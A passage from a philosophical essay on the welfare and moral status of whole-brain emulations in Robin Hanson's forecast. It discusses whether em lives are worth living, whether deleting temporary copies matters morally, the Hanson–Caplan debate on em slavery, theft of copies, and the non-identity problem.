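However, the scores probably don't measure how it feels to live in poverty. The poverty line was about $16,800 per person per year in the United States and $950 in Nigeria. In the 2024 round, the median American answer implied a score of 11 for a year at the American line, while the median Nigerian answer implied 36 for a year at the Nigerian one. Life on $16,800 is unlikely to be worth less than a third as much as life on $950. The Americans were probably reacting in part to how far their income would fall. Respondents also knew that their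 families would become poor with them, and when the drug cost half their income, effects on the family were among the common reasons for refusing it.

A question about whole lives avoids some of these problems. 67% of respondents thought most people in their country would rather live free from poverty and die at 50 than live in poverty until 75. Neither option involves losing an income the person was used to. But the choice implies only that a year in poverty is worth less than two-thirds of a year free from it, so a year in poverty could still be well above the neutral level.

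Ems would differ from these respondents in ways that mostly support Hanson's case. They would not go hungry or fall ill, they might have no children to support, and employers would have chosen them for being content with little. But the survey asked about a shortage of money, whereas ems would be short of time. Respondents who feared poverty may have pictured bad food and unpaid bills, which would not trouble an em, or losing everything they did outside work, which would. Healthy, well-fed people who work nearly all their waking hours would be a better comparison, but we can learn little about them from the evidence on poor countries.

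### One lawyer, judged three ways

Suppose the optimistic story comes true for one em, a distant copy of the contract lawyer in Hanson's 1994 essay. She works sixteen hours a day, likes drafting and gets on well with her colleagues. She ends the day on a virtual beach, where she usually thinks about the next morning's contract. She has no partner or children and does not miss having them. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good for the person living it, and three common accounts lead to different conclusions about hers.

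If welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, whether an emulation's life is worth living depends only on how her days feel. On this view, if she has sixteen hours of mild enjoyment a day and little pain, her life is worth living. Having no family is bad for her only if it makes her days feel worse.

If welfare consists of getting what one wants, she does at least as well, because she wants very little that she lacks. The usual objection is that people who have never had much may learn not to want it, so their contentment is weaker evidence of a good life than it seems. Unlike them, she remembers her original's life and knows what a holiday or a marriage is like, but someone selected her because she does not mind losing such things. Her satisfied desires therefore count in favour of her life, but they do not show that she would have chosen it from a full set of options.

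The third account holds that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include knowledge, achievement, friendship, love, play and control over one's own life. The lawyer has skill and achievement, some friendship and hardly any play, and her control over her life depends on whether she could really stop. Her life seems to contain less good on this account than on the others. Most versions would still rate it as poor but above the neutral level, because lacking a good thing is not the same as suffering a bad one. They might rate the life of a devoted hermit similarly.

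Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that many moral intuitions depend on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. This warning applies only partly to ems. If an em needs no physical rest, it may be a mistake to pity her for working late. But her mind is a close copy of a human one, so a list of goods drawn up for humans should still fit her fairly well.

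The accounts differ much more on Armstrong's worry. Another version of the lawyer might be driven to work and want to go on living, but never enjoy any of it.

| Account of welfare | Contented lawyer | Driven, joyless lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Worth living | Neutral at best, and bad if she suffers |
| Satisfied desire | Worth living | Worth living, if she gets what she wants |
| Objective goods | Worth living, but narrow | Unclear, since achievement may not make up for joylessness |

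Only the desire account clearly favours the second life, and some of its defenders would hesitate. They might count only desires that she endorses on reflection, which would exclude a craving that an addict does not endorse. Someone who defends the em world but measures welfare by pleasure, as many utilitarians do, cannot rely on her wish to continue. The value of a trillion lawyers like her could then be zero or less, and the case for creating ems would depend on how many resembled the first lawyer rather than the second.

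## Temporary copies and the moral weight of deletion

Unlike the contented lawyer, who ends her day on a virtual beach, most ems in Hanson's forecast would be temporary copies, which he calls "spurs". A spur would begin at the start of a working day and end or retire by its close. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in an em economy, and many of their tasks to take about an hour as they experience it.

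Employers would use temporary copies mainly to cut costs. An em who works eight hours a day still needs hardware for the sixteen hours in which she sleeps, rests and sees friends. An employer who copies her when she is fresh, and deletes the copy when it finishes the job, pays for hardware only while the copy is working. Each hour of work then needs a third as much hardware, or half as much if she would have worked twelve hours a day. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three. The drawback is that the original em learns nothing from the task, because the copy's memories are deleted with it.

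Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how employers could also gain from the fact that people work much better at some moments than at others. An employer could save an em's state regularly, find the moment when she was at her best, and start a new copy from that moment for every short task. If a job needed background reading, the employer could save her again once she had done it. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Employers could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next round, and delete the rest.

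Deletion can also protect secrets, and Hanson mentions auditing as one use. Suppose an em auditor called Ruth makes a copy of herself at 9:00 to read a firm's confidential accounts while she spends the day with another client. The copy reports whether it found fraud, and the firm deletes it at 17:00 so that nothing else leaks.

Ems who had lived for years could also be deleted. Forum participants worried about this happening in recessions, and some expected employers to wipe out vast numbers of ems as soon as they became slightly obsolete. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes Hanson's line that "when life is cheap, death can be cheap as well". Hanson argues that, as with software, erasing the last copy of a valuable em may be an enormous loss, but erasing a typical copy loses very little. The reviewer questions ("Really?") his view that people could usually see the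 deletion of an em copied a few hours ago as "a rather small loss".

### Is deletion like forgetting an evening?

Hanson's defence goes back to a 1994 essay in which he imagines an em making a copy for a venture that could pay off well but will probably fail. If it fails, the copy runs out of money and loses its brain and body. Many people would regard this as death and refuse to take part. Others might think it little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, because "they" would lose only what had happened since the copying. Hanson expects evolution to favour the second attitude.

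The computer scientist Lance Fortnow was less sure, writing in *Robin Hansons Ems* (2016) that ems may not want short working lives if they are just human emulations. Hanson replied in a comment that he was assuming cultural adaptation more than rationality, because a culture can pressure people into "finding ways to be okay" with what it needs.

That forecast may well be right, but it does not support the idea that deletion is harmless. Ems who do not mind deletion will get more of the work whether deletion is as bad as death or no worse than forgetting, so the popularity of their attitude cannot settle the matter, just as an em's wish to live could not settle Armstrong's doubts about its happiness. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 2* mentions a suggestion by Varki (2009) that optimistic illusions helped early humans by offsetting their fear of death. If so, comforting but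 false beliefs about death have been useful before.

A strong feeling that Ruth's copy is dying at 17:00 is not good evidence either, for the same reason. Humans probably dread death because the dread kept their ancestors alive, and none of those ancestors had a copy.

An em might also fully understand what deletion involves and not mind. This would spare it much fear, but the em could still lose something by being deleted, just as a depressed man who doesn't mind dying may have good years ahead of him.

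### The copy that ends at 17:00

On the most widely accepted view, death is bad for someone because it takes away good life that they would otherwise have had. By deleting Ruth's copy, the firm takes 200 years from it if it could have had 200 more good years, but only an hour if nobody would have paid for its hardware after 18:00. The view therefore has an awkward implication, which is that the poorer a copy is, the less its deletion seems to matter.

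The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, rejects the simplest version of this view because it makes death worst right after someone begins to exist. He also considers how strongly the individual who dies is tied, by things like memory, desire and character, to the one who would have enjoyed the lost years. A fetus has almost no such ties to its future, so he thinks its death is a much smaller misfortune than a young adult's.

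Ruth's copy differs from the fetus, even though it is only eight hours old, because it started with all of Ruth's memories and plans. Its ties to its own next day would be as strong as any adult's. To use invented numbers, if these ties halved every 25 years, the 200 lost years would count as about 36, which is still a very large loss.

McMahan would not accept that Ruth's survival makes up for this. He counts psychological connections only within the same functioning brain, and says he would have no self-interested reason to care about the future if a perfect replica were about to replace him. It is unclear how to apply this to ems, who have no brain tissue. If the computer takes the brain's place, an em might count as dying each time it moved to another machine. *Identity, the badness of death, and a life-processes basis* argues that, even for humans, McMahan's brain-based view of survival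 and his psychological account of death's badness leave it unclear what ultimately makes death bad.

Derek Parfit thought that what matters could survive in another body. In McMahan's retelling of his argument, a surgeon transplants a dying man's two brain hemispheres into the bodies of the man's two brothers. If the surgeon had transplanted only one, the man would have survived. With two transplants, there are two different people afterwards, and he cannot be both. But his prospects can hardly be as bad as death merely because both operations worked. Parfit concluded that being the same person is not what matters, and that the man's relation to each survivor contains most of what does.

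A second example is very close to Ruth's case. Parfit (1987) imagines that a scanner sends a replica of him to Mars but leaves him on Earth, where he will die a few days later. The replica will live for another forty years, look after his children and write the book he had planned. Parfit calls his own prospect "about as good as ordinary survival". On this view, the copy loses eight hours of experience, along with any good idea or new friendship from those hours, and Ruth carries on with almost everything else the copy cares about.

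Philosophers are divided about cases like these. Shulman cites a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. He points out that the question was only about a person's later selves. Ruth at 18:00 is more like the copy's sibling, so a philosopher could think the traveller survives and still think that the copy dies.

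Others would say that the copy is a person and that its claim to go on living does not depend on how much it would lose by dying. McMahan thinks it can be seriously wrong to kill a man who has one day left and will spend it in bed, because doing so fails to respect him as an autonomous person. Susanne Burri, in her doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, explains why death can be bad for a person by appealing to that person's capacity to shape their life by their own ideas of the good. Ruth's copy has that capacity as fully as Ruth does. If the copy asked at 16:50 to go on living, deleting it would be seriously wrong on this view, however many other copies there were.

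### The same copy ten years later

Suppose instead that the firm keeps the copy on for ten years and then wants its hardware back. By then the copy has learned another trade, married a colleague and mostly lost touch with Ruth.

If the amount of future lost is what counts, deletion is now slightly less bad, because it takes away 190 years instead of 200. With the invented discount for weakening ties, the loss is still about 36. The copy's claim as a person is as strong as before. The answer changes most on Parfit's view. Ruth shares the copy's childhood memories and much of its temperament, but she cannot take over its marriage or finish its work, so her survival preserves far less of what it cares about.

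The comparison with the party changes in the same way. Forgetting one evening is trivial, but people dread a brain injury that would make them forget ten years and a marriage. Hanson's defence is therefore fairly strong for copies that last a few hours, if Parfit is roughly right, but much weaker for copies with lives of their own. It is hard to say at what point the defence weakens. Hanson is unsure whether identity fades gradually or in steps as copies diverge, and he expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly.

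The worry about mass deletion mostly concerns ems of this second kind. A slump or a new technology could also leave no copy of a particular em running, and even Hanson says that erasing every copy of a trained em might be a great loss.

### Ems who would accept deletion

Shulman's paper is about ems who would accept deletion. He defines a superorganism as a group of related ems ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Some might accept deletion because they agree with Parfit about survival, while others might accept it even though they regard it as death. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

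He expects competition to favour such groups, because they would be so productive that ems who insist on surviving could not afford hardware. The groups could also make their members more loyal. Suppose an em who cares only about her own future selves is about to split into two. If she cares equally about both, she will want them to care equally about each other, so she has a reason to change their values before they exist.

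Frequent deletion would keep those values stable. A group could replace each police officer with a fresh copy of the same trusted em before the officer's loyalties drifted. Shulman thinks this could help enforce treaties or a liberal constitution, but also a permanent dictatorship. Frequent deletion might also make war more likely, since a group that had no qualms about deleting its members might accept losing 90% of them in exchange for victory.

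The soldier's willingness to die shows that she thinks the cause is worth her life, but her death is just as great a loss. If someone trained her to feel willing, her willingness is also weaker evidence of what she would have chosen without the training.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that ems would need so much devotion. He also thinks a workforce made up only of short-lived copies of one em would innovate less, because there may be no easy way to combine what the copies learn into a single mind. If he is right, some ems would have to live long enough to become good at particular jobs, and they would have the most to lose from deletion.

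### Can Ruth agree on the copy's behalf?

Hanson would rely on contracts instead. He suggests that an em could agree before copying that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay to keep running. He compares the copy's situation to that of farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land did not produce enough.

Ruth's agreement has more force than a parent's promise on behalf of a child, because at 9:01 the copy remembers making the agreement and why it seemed sensible. But people can usually withdraw their consent to something this serious. A patient who has signed a consent form can still change her mind on the way to the operating theatre, and few people would want a court to enforce a contract to die.

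Ruth has a reason to read the terms carefully if she cares about the copy's future as she does about her own, but she may agree to almost anything if she thinks of the copy as somebody else. Her consent would then offer it very little protection. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* expected egoists who do not identify with their copies to consent with minimal assurances or none.

It would be better to ask the copy at 17:00 whether it accepts deletion. If Hanson is right about ems' attitudes, few would refuse, and sparing those few would not cost much. Reason's reviewer thought that resistance to deletion could be a huge source of conflict, but that copies with only enough energy and computing time for their task could do little about it. A copy with a right to refuse would therefore also need some hardware to run on. This right matters more for the ten-year copy, because an agreement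 to end when the money runs out could still apply long after the copy had stopped resembling the em who made it.

### Slow retirement and archives

The cost of running an em falls roughly in proportion to its speed, so Hanson expects some copies to retire at low speed. Retiring one copy this way costs very little, but retiring every copy could cost more than an em on a subsistence wage can pay. Suppose Ruth makes ten temporary copies on each of 250 working days a year, and they all retire at a thousandth of her speed. After one year of her time, running the 2,500 retired copies would cost two and a half times as much as running Ruth, and the cost would keep growing as she made more.

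Retirees running at a millionth of Ruth's speed would cost almost nothing, but they might not experience much life. If Ruth runs at a thousand times human speed, which Hanson expects to be typical, they would experience just under nine hours per calendar year. He thinks the em era may last only a year or two, and that instability in em society would limit how long retirees could expect to survive.

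Archiving means storing the copy without running it. Ems could afford to do this often, but a stored copy experiences nothing, and unless someone eventually pays to run it again, it is no better off than a deleted one. Storage is also risky, because anyone who stole the archive could torture or enslave the copy, and the archive of Ruth's copy would still contain the client's secrets.

Archives would be most useful in a recession. Ems who could no longer pay for their hardware might be able to wait in storage until the economy recovered, which starving peasants could not do. Obsolete ems would have less reason to hope for revival, because no employer would need them back, so someone would have to revive them for their own sake.

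## Whether emulations would be slaves

An em can be desperately poor without being a slave. If her wages only just cover her hardware, she may still choose her clients and leave a firm that treats her badly. Another em might live in a virtual palace and have no say over where she works or how many copies of her exist. The forecast of subsistence wages doesn't settle which case would be typical. Hanson said in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that supply and demand predicts the price of a trade but not who owns what, so it can't show whether ems would be slaves or full citizens.

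Hanson and Caplan argued about whether emulations would be slaves in the summer of 2016. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviewed the history and distinguished control over a person's actions, income and pain. Someone who has all three kinds of control over another person owns a slave, but owners have used them in different ways. On galleys and cotton plantations, they dictated each action and threatened pain. Domestic slaves and skilled craftsmen often decided the details of their own work and kept some of what they earned, which let a few buy their freedom. Some slaves in southern American cities found their own jobs and lodgings and paid their owners a fixed sum plus a share of their income.

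Free workers sometimes accept similar terms, and Hanson thinks the main difference is how easily a worker can change jobs. The copied lawyer who borrowed the price of her hardware is an ordinary debtor if her lender can claim only money. If the lender can also pick her employer and switch her off for refusing, she is close to being a slave.

### What an owner would gain

Domar (1969) argues in *The Causes of Slavery* that an owner motivated by profit will free a slave only if the extra output from a free worker exceeds the extra cost of employing one. That condition is Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws, where Pf and Ps are what a free worker and a slave produce, Wf is the free worker's wage, and Ws is the cost of keeping the slave alive.

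In the illustrative economy from earlier, the first em could earn 100 and cost 2 to run, so the right-hand side of Domar's rule is 98. An owner would keep her as a slave even if she worked at half the pace of a free em. Once copying has pushed the wage down to 2, the right-hand side is zero, and an owner profits more from free workers if they are at all more productive than slaves. Domar concluded that in a society at subsistence the ownership of human beings "becomes pointless". Hanson made the same point to io9, saying that high wages had tempted slavers.

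At subsistence wages, even a small cost of control could wipe out an owner's profit. A reader of Hanson's review pointed out that if ems earned 0.1% more than their running costs, monitoring that cost another 0.1% would use up the owner's surplus. But the reader added that an owner could avoid this by teaching one em to fear punishment, copying her, and only pretending to be ready to punish the copies. This would spread the cost of the training over all of them.

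Under Domar's rule, Hanson's argument fails if fear makes an em produce more than she would as a free worker. The left-hand side is then negative, and slavery is profitable even at a wage of 2. Competition would magnify the difference, because free ems who produced slightly less than slaves could not cover their hardware costs and would lose their jobs to copies of the slaves.

Slavery would also be most profitable at the start, when ems were scarce and governments were deciding their legal status. It could stay profitable for as long as free ems demanded more than their running costs. If an em cost 2 to run and no free em would work for less than 5, an owner would gain 3 from each slave who worked as well as a free em.

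The historical evidence gives Hanson some support. Domar's main case was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later, after wars and migration had made labour scarce. Yet serfdom did not return to England when the Black Death made labour scarce there, and Domar needed a political explanation for why. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model that allows for both outcomes. Scarce labour encourages coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, but it also discourages coercion by improving workers' alternatives. Coercion increases only if the effect on prices is larger.

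Cheap copying would reverse both effects. It would lower the value of an em's work, as Hanson says, but it would also worsen ems' alternatives, and in the model employers coerce workers more when those workers have poor alternatives. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie tested which effect was stronger, using data on 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757, and found that scarcer labour increased coercion overall. This favours Hanson, but every village in the data already had serfs, so the result concerns how harshly lords used their power and can't show that abundant labour would have ended it.

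### Caplan's case

Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of ems to be slaves in effect, with little human personality. He argues that most people will not see ems as human, so the law won't treat them as human either. Humans will at first choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in, and without moral or legal barriers they will choose out of self-interest. He thinks the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know exactly what each worker can do. With ems, an employer could find out by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and recording what they achieve. The employer could then demand as much from every other copy under threat of horrible pain. Caplan sees little reason for this control to loosen later, because owners will have picked docile people who are unlikely to organise a rebellion.

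The claim about sympathy is a prediction about human psychology, and the evidence for it is thin. In a later post, Caplan said people would treat ems worse than they treat other mammals and closer to the way they treat characters in a video game. He cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes reverse as soon as someone turns out to be a machine. One reader called this extremely weak evidence and described a story in which a character feels terrible guilt for hurting a household robot that shrieks. Unlike a video-game character, an em could also argue for its own rights as well as the person it came from could.

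Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he replied that the first people scanned must therefore either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. He expects them to be highly paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. Such people would presumably demand legal guarantees before being scanned, and their families would notice if they disappeared and were forced to work.

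This makes slavery on the first day unlikely, but it gives less protection later. The volunteers could not supervise every future copy, and Hanson accepts that if the law allowed slavery, one productive slave could be copied to fill every slave job in the economy. He therefore thinks the number of slaves would depend on how many jobs slaves do better than free ems.

### Does fear make people work better?

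Hanson thinks threats of pain help only with the most routine and physical labour. He thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that torture would not make them more productive in the long run. Caplan replied that research on motivation mostly covers workers who can quit, and that employers avoid inflicting pain because those workers would leave. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not leave, feared execution and quickly produced a bomb. He says Soviet and Nazi labour camps had poor output because their main purpose was to crush enemies.

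Caplan is right that we can't tell what would happen to captive workers from how free workers behave. But the Soviet bomb is a single case, and American scientists had built the same weapon a few years earlier without facing execution if they failed. The example shows that frightened people can do brilliant work, but not that fear improved it.

One of Caplan's readers argued that slaves should always produce at least as much as free workers, because an owner can offer every reward an employer can and add threats. Another, who had employed a prisoner on work release, said the man worked better after he was free, because before then he had been too afraid of being sent back to prison to disagree with his boss. An owner can promise a slave money or freedom but can also break the promise, and a slave who knows this has less reason to volunteer a good idea.

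#### How much would owners know?

Caplan accepts that owners in the past often rewarded slaves as well as punishing them. He thinks they did this because they did not know how much each slave could do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine-tenths of his workforce. Caplan expects that owners of ems could test copies to learn what the rest can achieve, then set a demanding quota that nearly all of them would meet.

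In a comment on Caplan's post, the blogger Peter McCluskey objected that this works only if tasks stay much the same for a long time. A human who checked on fast ems once a day would see them only once every three or four years of the ems' time. McCluskey compared the ems to crews on long sea voyages a few centuries ago. Top managers might do thousands of years of work between visits. Humans would therefore need ems to supervise other ems, and McCluskey expected those managers to sympathise with their workers.

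His objection is strong for ems with long careers and varied work, but much weaker for temporary copies. If most ems do tasks that last about an hour, an employer can give the same task to a hundred copies and learn fairly precisely what they can do. Even then, the comparison is a better measure of how fast a lawyer drafts a contract than of whether she would have spotted a problem nobody asked her about.

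It is also not certain that managers would be sympathetic. Caplan says plantation owners chose overseers for their lack of sympathy, and an em owner could search for the same trait and copy it.

### Docility and revolt

In 1994 Hanson warned that treating ems as property, or as "non-human slaves like dogs", might be especially unwise. He argued that short people do not rise up and kill tall people partly because some of their best friends are tall, whereas slaves and other sharply segregated groups have rebelled. He advised letting ems live and work among humans and use the same financial institutions.

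Caplan thinks owners would avoid revolts by choosing whom to copy. In his opening critique of *The Age of Em*, he asked why ems would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. He later added that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. Slave owners once sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason, and he sees copying as a quicker way to get docile slaves.

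Hanson, in *My Caplan Turing Test*, answered that docility could matter that much only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. In that case, he argued, slavery would be at a disadvantage against free labour, because owners would either face those rebellions or use extremely docile workers who lacked initiative. He had found no data on docility among historical slaves. In modern personality research, docility is part of a trait called passivity, which goes with agreeableness, neuroticism and low openness. Of these, only agreeableness suggests better work in most jobs, and neurotic people are less productive.

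These are averages, though, and an employer could search billions of people for an exception. Hanson's own wage forecast relies on such a search, since he expects employers to find a few people who are extremely able and content with very little. If such people exist, there may also be a few who are extremely able and obedient.

Caplan's stronger claim is that ems would hardly have human personalities. Hanson had challenged him to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged the claims he picked from them about 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson put the figure at 63%, and said it would fall to 31% without the objections that treated ems as literally robot-like. Caplan thinks ems would never disagree with one another or make excuses, and would be upset only by disappointing their masters. Ems like that seem much less likely than merely obedient ones. An obedient lawyer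 can still grieve for a friend or argue about a clause, and engineers who can make only limited tweaks to a brain could not easily remove those abilities without damaging her work.

### The history of slavery

Hanson's review found that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common. He put their share of the population at about 10% in both the Roman Empire and the American South, and about 0.3% worldwide today. Most became slaves through war. High interest rates usually made it unprofitable to raise children for future work, so slave populations shrank unless new captives arrived, and some owners worked their slaves to death. The American South was unusual because owners there raised slaves from birth.

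The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, said some of Hanson's claims about slavery were wrong. He wrote that slaves made up at least 25% of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had dismissed the sexual abuse of slaves by white men as an overrated issue because they fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. Hansen called this estimate low and wrote that up to 10% of former slaves told African American interviewers that their father was white. He added that even 1–2% could mean that many owners had fathered a slave. Hansen also knew of no historian who treats indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery, as Hanson seemed to.

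The correction about numbers matters most for ems because it shows that slavery can become a large part of a commercial economy. According to Econlib, economists established that owning slaves in the South was profitable, with average returns of 8–10%, about what other capital earned. Hanson had also suggested that weak credit markets might explain why southern slaves did not buy their freedom on credit, although he thought plantation productivity was a more likely reason. Hansen pointed out that the South had well-developed credit markets, which financed slave purchases. This suggests that better finance might not be enough to free ems, although credit for owners does not mean that slaves could borrow.

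Copying would also remove one of the historical limits Hanson describes. An owner of ems could get another adult worker without a war or twenty years of raising a child. The owner would also lose little by working one copy to death if an earlier backup could replace her.

In the later *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, Hanson reconsiders what made slavery harmful after reading a book of advice that southern slave owners wrote for one another. Owners seemed to threaten pain mostly to enforce rules about matters such as when to sleep, what to wear and whom to marry, and relatively seldom to make slaves work harder. Many owners also let overseers punish slaves as they liked, so a few brutal overseers could do great harm. Hanson thinks fiercer competition might reduce this kind of control if such control is inefficient. But people who enjoy dominating others may be willing to pay to do so, and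 ems with subsistence-level costs would be very cheap to dominate.

### What depends on the law

Nobody can confidently answer three empirical questions about ems: whether people will sympathise with them, how much tests reveal, and whether fear improves skilled work. Experience with human workers gives Hanson the better case on the third. Caplan's other premises depend mostly on the law. An employer can threaten test copies with death only where the law permits it, and the threat to each later copy works only if that copy can't leave. Caplan himself says a credible threat to quit makes a massive difference to how workers and employers divide what they produce.

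An em's right to quit would have to include the right to move her mind to other hardware, and it would help if she could afford to run there while she looked for work. Hanson points out that ems who fall on hard times can run more slowly and stay free. A lawyer with enough savings for one day at her usual speed could last a hundred calendar days at a hundredth of that speed, but she would experience no more than a day and might miss every job that came up.

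Hanson expects ordinary debt to work well enough that employers would rarely need slavery, but he also reports that most slavery today is debt bondage. So an em who begins life owing money for her own brain would need legal limits on what her lender can do, and a way to enforce them.

Bans on em slavery are more likely to last if free ems work at least as well as slaves, because a country then loses little by banning slavery. If slaves are more productive, countries that allow slavery will grow faster, and the others will come under pressure to relax their bans.

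### What this does to the moral argument

If Caplan is right that ems will work under credible threats of agony, many ems may not have the good lives that defenders of the em world count on.

But Caplan describes two different workforces. An owner needs threats to control capable ems who would rather not obey. If the owner can find capable people who enjoy obeying, he gains nothing by hurting them. The worst suffering might then fall on the few dozen copies in the tests, while billions of later copies worked contentedly. Those billions might still have lives worth living, especially if welfare consists of pleasure. The objection would then be that they were servants, which may be wrong even if they were content.

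The worst outcome would probably be if owners selected for docility with only partial success and punished the ems who still resisted. The total harm would depend on how often that happened, which neither Hanson nor Caplan offers a way to estimate.

### Stolen copies

Even a country that gave ems full rights would have to protect them from theft. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole one copy of an em could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. He thought ems might prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in, and might refuse to travel as data without strong cryptography.

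Low wages would make some thefts pointless. In a trade where ems earn just their running costs, a pirate who set a stolen lawyer to ordinary work would have to buy the same hardware and would make no profit. The danger is greater where a family of copies keeps its price above cost. If the family charges 4 for work that costs 2, a pirate can undercut it and still make money without having paid for any training. Low wages would not remove two other dangers that Hanson described to io9: thieves might torture a copy for secrets, and a credible threat to steal and torture one would give them great power over the original.

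A pirate might not need to use pain to make the stolen lawyer work. He could run her in an exact replica of her office and let her believe that she was working for her usual firm. If she became suspicious, he could restart her from the morning's backup and try again.

Hanson believes good design can keep computers secure from theft, and cites operating systems whose core has a mathematical proof of security. Caplan disagreed. Such a proof would not stop a trusted employee from selling a copy of an emulation, and the theft could be hard to discover because the original would not be missing. Torturing the copy would leave no physical evidence either. But running a million stolen copies at full speed would take a lot of electricity and cooling, which inspectors could look for. A pirate who ran only a few, or ran many very slowly, would be much harder to find.

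## Whether it is wrong to create a worker whose life is worth living

Suppose an em economy prevents both slavery and theft. A copy of the contract lawyer can quit, refuse further copying and move her mind to other hardware. She likes drafting and is glad to exist, and her pay just covers her running costs. An investor lent her the money for her first hardware because he expected a profit. He would not have made the loan if he had needed to offer her better terms, and she would never have existed, so it is hard to say what she could complain about.

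### Wronging someone without making her worse off

Intuitively, an act can wrong a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. By that standard, creating the lawyer does not wrong her, because she would otherwise have had no life, and the life she has is worth living. Philosophers call this puzzle the non-identity problem because it arises when a choice affects which people will exist as well as how well they will live.

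The usual examples involve human conception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that parents who wait even a split second will probably conceive a different child, because a different sperm will reach the egg. Large policies have the same effect on whole populations. *Persons in Prospect* imagines people in the twenty-second century who commute on foot and read by candlelight because people today wasted resources. If we had been thriftier, different couples would have conceived different children, so these people cannot say we made them worse off. Most of us still think the waste would be wrong.

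Many philosophers respond by giving up the idea that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off. They instead compare the total welfare in each possible future. This comparison does not support an objection to the investor, because the lawyer's life is worth living and so adds to the total.

A human child's identity depends on a particular sperm and egg, but an em copy's identity depends on the saved state it starts from. The investor could therefore have started the same copy from the same backup at the same moment and charged her less interest. When he says that she could not have existed on better terms, he means only that he was unwilling to offer them. This does not excuse him, just as a father who underfeeds his son is not excused by saying he would never have had the boy if he had known he must feed him properly.

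The philosopher Melinda Roberts makes a similar argument about humans. She compares a person's life with the better life that the same person could have had, not only with what would have happened otherwise. For human children, she needs a disputed argument about probability, since any particular child was very unlikely to exist whatever the parents did. The argument is simpler for a copy, because an investor can start it on any terms he likes.

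This defeats the excuse of an investor who could easily have offered more, but it is less damaging to one who could not. In the illustrative economy, where copying has driven the wage down to 2 and an em costs 2 to run, an investor who paid 3 would lose 1 on every copy. He could do that as charity, but nobody could fund many copies that way.

### Kavka's slave child

Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) presents the best-known test case for the puzzle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a couple sign a binding contract with a wealthy man, who pays them $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. The couple were not otherwise planning to have children, so without the contract the child would almost certainly never have existed. Kavka called what the couple did outrageous.

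The philosopher David Boonin thinks that choices like this are not wrong if the child's life is worth having. In ordinary life, people who fare badly have usually been made worse off by something, and he suggests that we see wrongdoing out of habit even in the unusual cases where they have not. The encyclopedia replies that people who know the puzzle well keep in mind the difference between faring badly and being made worse off, and still condemn such choices. That seems right about the slave child, since most people who fully accept that the child would not otherwise have existed will still be appalled by the couple.

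Creating someone can therefore be wrong even if their life is worth living. But Kavka's couple sold their child into slavery, which the investor has not done. Suppose instead that the wealthy man pays for the child's upbringing, and the child grows up free but owes him $50,000 at eighteen. This is much less disturbing, but it still troubles us, partly because the child never agreed to the debt, whereas the lawyer's copy remembers agreeing to hers.

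### Rights and consent

James Woodward argues that an act can violate someone's rights without making them worse off. In his example, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saves Smith's life but still wrongs him. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) gives the example of a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the restroom because he thinks she should eat something healthier. She may be no worse off, but he should have left her order alone.

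On this view, Kavka's couple violate the child's right not to be a slave. Derek Parfit replied that a person who is glad of the choice that created them may in effect have waived the right. Surgeons rely on similar reasoning when they perform urgent heart surgery on an unconscious patient. The philosopher David Velleman answered that being glad to be born does not waive a child's right to be born into good enough circumstances.

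An investor in ems could ask a copy in her first minute whether she accepts the terms, and ask again a month later, instead of guessing. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that if a digital mind can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. But they do not think consent is always enough to protect the mind. Someone may have engineered it to consent, or one unusually compliant individual may copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass because employers want compliance.

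There is also some doubt about which right subsistence pay would violate, since the lawyer can leave and nobody owns her. She may have a stronger complaint about her long hours than about her low pay, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to rest and leisure. If she has that right, an investor whose terms leave her no time off violates it, even though she prefers this life to never existing.

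A rights-based objection also has to avoid implying that the wrong people are to blame. If creating someone who will be a slave always violates that person's rights, an enslaved couple who have a child would seem to wrong the child. Most of us would blame the enslavers instead. An em who agrees to be copied because she wants company, and who did not set the wages, may be more like the enslaved parents than like Kavka's couple.

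### What creators owe

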